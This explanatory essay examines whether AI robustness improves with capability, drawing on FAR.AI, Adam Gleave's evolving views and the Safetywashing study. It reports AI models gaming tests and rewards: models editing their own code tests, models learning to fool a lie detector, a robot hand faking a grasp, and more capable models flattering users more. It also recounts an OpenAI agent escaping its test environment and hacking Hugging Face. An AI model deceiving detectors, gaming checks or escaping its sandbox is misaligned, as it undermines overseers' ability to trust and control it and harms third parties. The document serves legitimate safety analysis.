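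If AI systems never become robust, even a well-intentioned one could be tricked into acting against people's interests, and states would have good reason to try. FAR.AI considers whether threats of retaliation could keep the peace, as with nuclear weapons. It thinks this would be less stable than nuclear deterrence because it is often hard to tell who launched a cyberattack. AI systems might instead agree not to attack one another, or one might become strong enough to defend itself against all the others.

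These probabilities are guesses with no model behind them. They also don't correspond neatly to the four combinations, because "after" could mean that capability brought robustness by itself, or that rich companies and automated researchers worked hard on robustness.

### Can the weakness repair itself?

FAR.AI says that a main system people can still fool isn't necessarily dangerous if it is aligned and capable enough to find and fix its own weaknesses. But a fragile helper system may be why the main system isn't aligned in the first place. A misaligned system that hardened itself would be worse than a fragile one, since testers could no longer use adversarial examples to expose it. The forum post *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment* adds that failing to find a successful attack doesn't prove that none exists, because people have misled language models in ways that no automated search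 had found.

Another reply is that people can correct the helper during training. When the main system finds an answer that the helper overrates, people mark it down, and the helper learns from the correction. The helper then only has to be right about the kind of answer that the main system currently produces. This is a good reply, and it explains why training on human feedback works as well as it does. The question then becomes how many corrections people have to make, since a more fragile helper needs more of them.

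FAR.AI answers that the main system may exploit the helper faster than people can respond, or may learn to fool the people too. In one well-known case, a simulated robot hand learned to look as if it was grasping an object when it wasn't. Reward models have also given high scores to gibberish, even after repeated rounds of new feedback.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, estimate how much improvement human comparisons can buy. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is how far training may move the main system from its starting point (the square of $d$ above), the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

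$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}}$$

When feedback is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ but raises the gain by only 41%. Doubling the gain would take a trillion comparisons. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, though a reward model with 70 billion parameters judged the comparisons instead of people. However, both the theory and the experiments use comparisons chosen in advance, whereas the reply is about fresh feedback on whatever the main system has just learned to do. Such feedback could be much more efficient, so the result is a warning against training for too long on a fixed set of judgements.

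Developers can also train the main system directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as judged by GPT-4, with such methods, so removing the separate reward model evidently doesn't solve the problem.

FAR.AI is more enthusiastic about methods that still work when a helper fails. For example, developers could regularly restore the main system to an earlier version and retrain it with the corrected helper. The helper would then only have to avoid falling for the same trick repeatedly. Several helpers of different kinds would also be harder to fool together, like the camera and microphone in the barn. But helpers built from the same underlying model will often fail together.

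FAR.AI has also tested a helper that detects lies, and Adam Gleave described the results in 2025 in The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*. When developers trained models against the detector, some training set-ups made the models much more honest, but others taught them to fool it. That is worse than no training, because the models still deceive and the detector no longer catches them. Larger models did not seem harder to check, and larger detectors could be much more accurate. These preliminary findings suggest that careful training can make a fragile helper useful.

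### Gleave's change of mind

FAR.AI does not appear to have published new versions of its three probabilities, but Gleave's view has changed. In 2024, he still thought attackers had a large advantage. By September 2025, he was cautiously optimistic about using several layers of defence, because many of the failures his team had found came from poor implementation. But in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* that November, Gleave (2025) reported that testers could still fully break leading models within a week.

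In 2026, The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* recorded a much larger change. Gleave had worked on robustness for a decade and was convinced for most of that time that nobody would solve it. He now thinks defenders have the advantage in one area, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long conversation. An attacker has to keep the model complying for thousands of words without triggering a monitor, whereas changing an image classifier's answer takes only one successful attack.

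This is good news for helpers that monitor conversations, but much less so for reward models. A reward model resembles the image classifier, since it takes an answer and returns a number. The main system can also keep trying throughout training and receives a score each time, while a person who attacks a commercial model risks losing their account. Gleave's new view therefore has little bearing on the danger that worried FAR.AI most in 2023.

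### Does safety improve with capability?

If general capability solves some safety problems, researchers could leave those to AI companies and work on the rest. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the problems that capability solves by comparing models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

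They combined each model's scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. This score was a weighted average, called the first principal component, with weights chosen to spread the models out as much as possible, and it accounted for about 71% of the variation in test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test and calculated how well the rankings agreed, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse. For image classifiers, they used accuracy on ImageNet as the capability score.

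These are the results for robustness, with higher test scores always meaning a more robust model:

| Robustness test | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-A, photographs that fooled an older network | 97.9 |
| ANLI, language questions written to fool older models | 81.5 |
| AdvGLUE, language questions with typos, paraphrases and similar changes | 65.5 |
| AdvGLUE++, stronger changes of wording | 45.8 |
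| Jailbreaks that add gibberish | −28.4 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4 |
| Jailbreaks written by an AI system | −42.8 |
| Pixel changes of up to eight steps | −41.8 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. More capable models clearly did better on fixed sets of difficult examples, but they did no better, and if anything slightly worse, against jailbreaks and pixel attacks. The AdvGLUE figure is weak evidence about attacks because the unaltered questions already had a correlation of 61.7%.

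Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to put less effort into problems that larger models will probably solve, and more into those that will persist. They also want training methods that make safety improve along with capability, so that later models benefit automatically.

Some readers of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary by members of the team, objected that more capable models also tend to be newer and their developers may have done more safety work on them, which could produce a correlation even if capability contributed nothing. They also objected that including more models with special safety training could lower a correlation. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't establish causes and may not hold for later models, but defended them as a practical starting point.

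Another weakness of the pixel result is that it comes from 63 networks that had already undergone adversarial training, which often lowers ordinary accuracy. The negative figure may therefore partly reflect how heavily each network was trained against attacks, and it is weak evidence of how greater capability would affect an ordinary network.

We would expect a high correlation if the sufficiency claim were true, but the correlation could also be high if the claim were false. Suppose three models, in order of capability, withstand 10%, 11% and 12% of attacks. The correlation is 100%, yet the best model fails against 88% of attacks, and the next one may not do much better. Low correlations don't refute the claim either, since its defenders can say that none of the models was capable enough. The study also compared only general chat models, so it provides no evidence about whether a narrow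 language system could be robust.

### Robust competence and robust aims

Most robustness tests measure whether a system stays competent when conditions change. Alignment researchers also want it to keep the intended goal. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to take parcels to the loading bay, which always has a yellow door. In a new warehouse, the yellow door belongs to a cupboard. The robot has lost competence if it crashes into the shelves, but if it carries every parcel to the cupboard, it is still competent and has the wrong goal. Researchers call this second failure goal misgeneralization.

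The arguments for the sufficiency claim mostly concern competence. A more capable robot might explain that people wanted the parcels in the loading bay, but that knowledge helps only if it affects where the robot goes. Greater competence could make the failure worse, because a more competent robot with the wrong aim would move more parcels to the wrong place.

Ren and colleagues distrust the distinction between knowing what is right and acting on it, and list it among several "dubious" verbal arguments about alignment. They point out that standard tests of how well models satisfy people's preferences have correlations of 62% to 79% with capability. But their own results suggest that knowing and acting don't always improve together. Scores on a test of whether models recognise everyday moral considerations had a correlation of 82.2% with capability. Scores for avoiding flattery, meaning not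 just repeating the answer a user prefers, had a correlation of −66.8%, so the more capable models tended to flatter more.

Gleave discussed a real case on The Cognitive Revolution in which an OpenAI agent, being tested without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, escaped its closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He sees this as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended. He considers the behaviour familiar, since earlier models cheated by editing the tests of their own code. In his view only its reach is new, because newer models can find unknown flaws in widely used software and break into another company.

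The agent was meant to hack only inside the test environment, but it also hacked successfully outside it. So a capable system can stay competent in new conditions without behaving as its developers intended. Gleave thinks the agent's training may have rewarded such behaviour, and he mainly blames poor monitoring, since Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The incident doesn't show that the agent had secret aims or that a main system exploited a helper. It also doesn't fully settle whether the problem lay in the agent's competence or its aims. Greater capability might help if the agent failed to understand where its test ended, but might not if it was pursuing a high score regardless.
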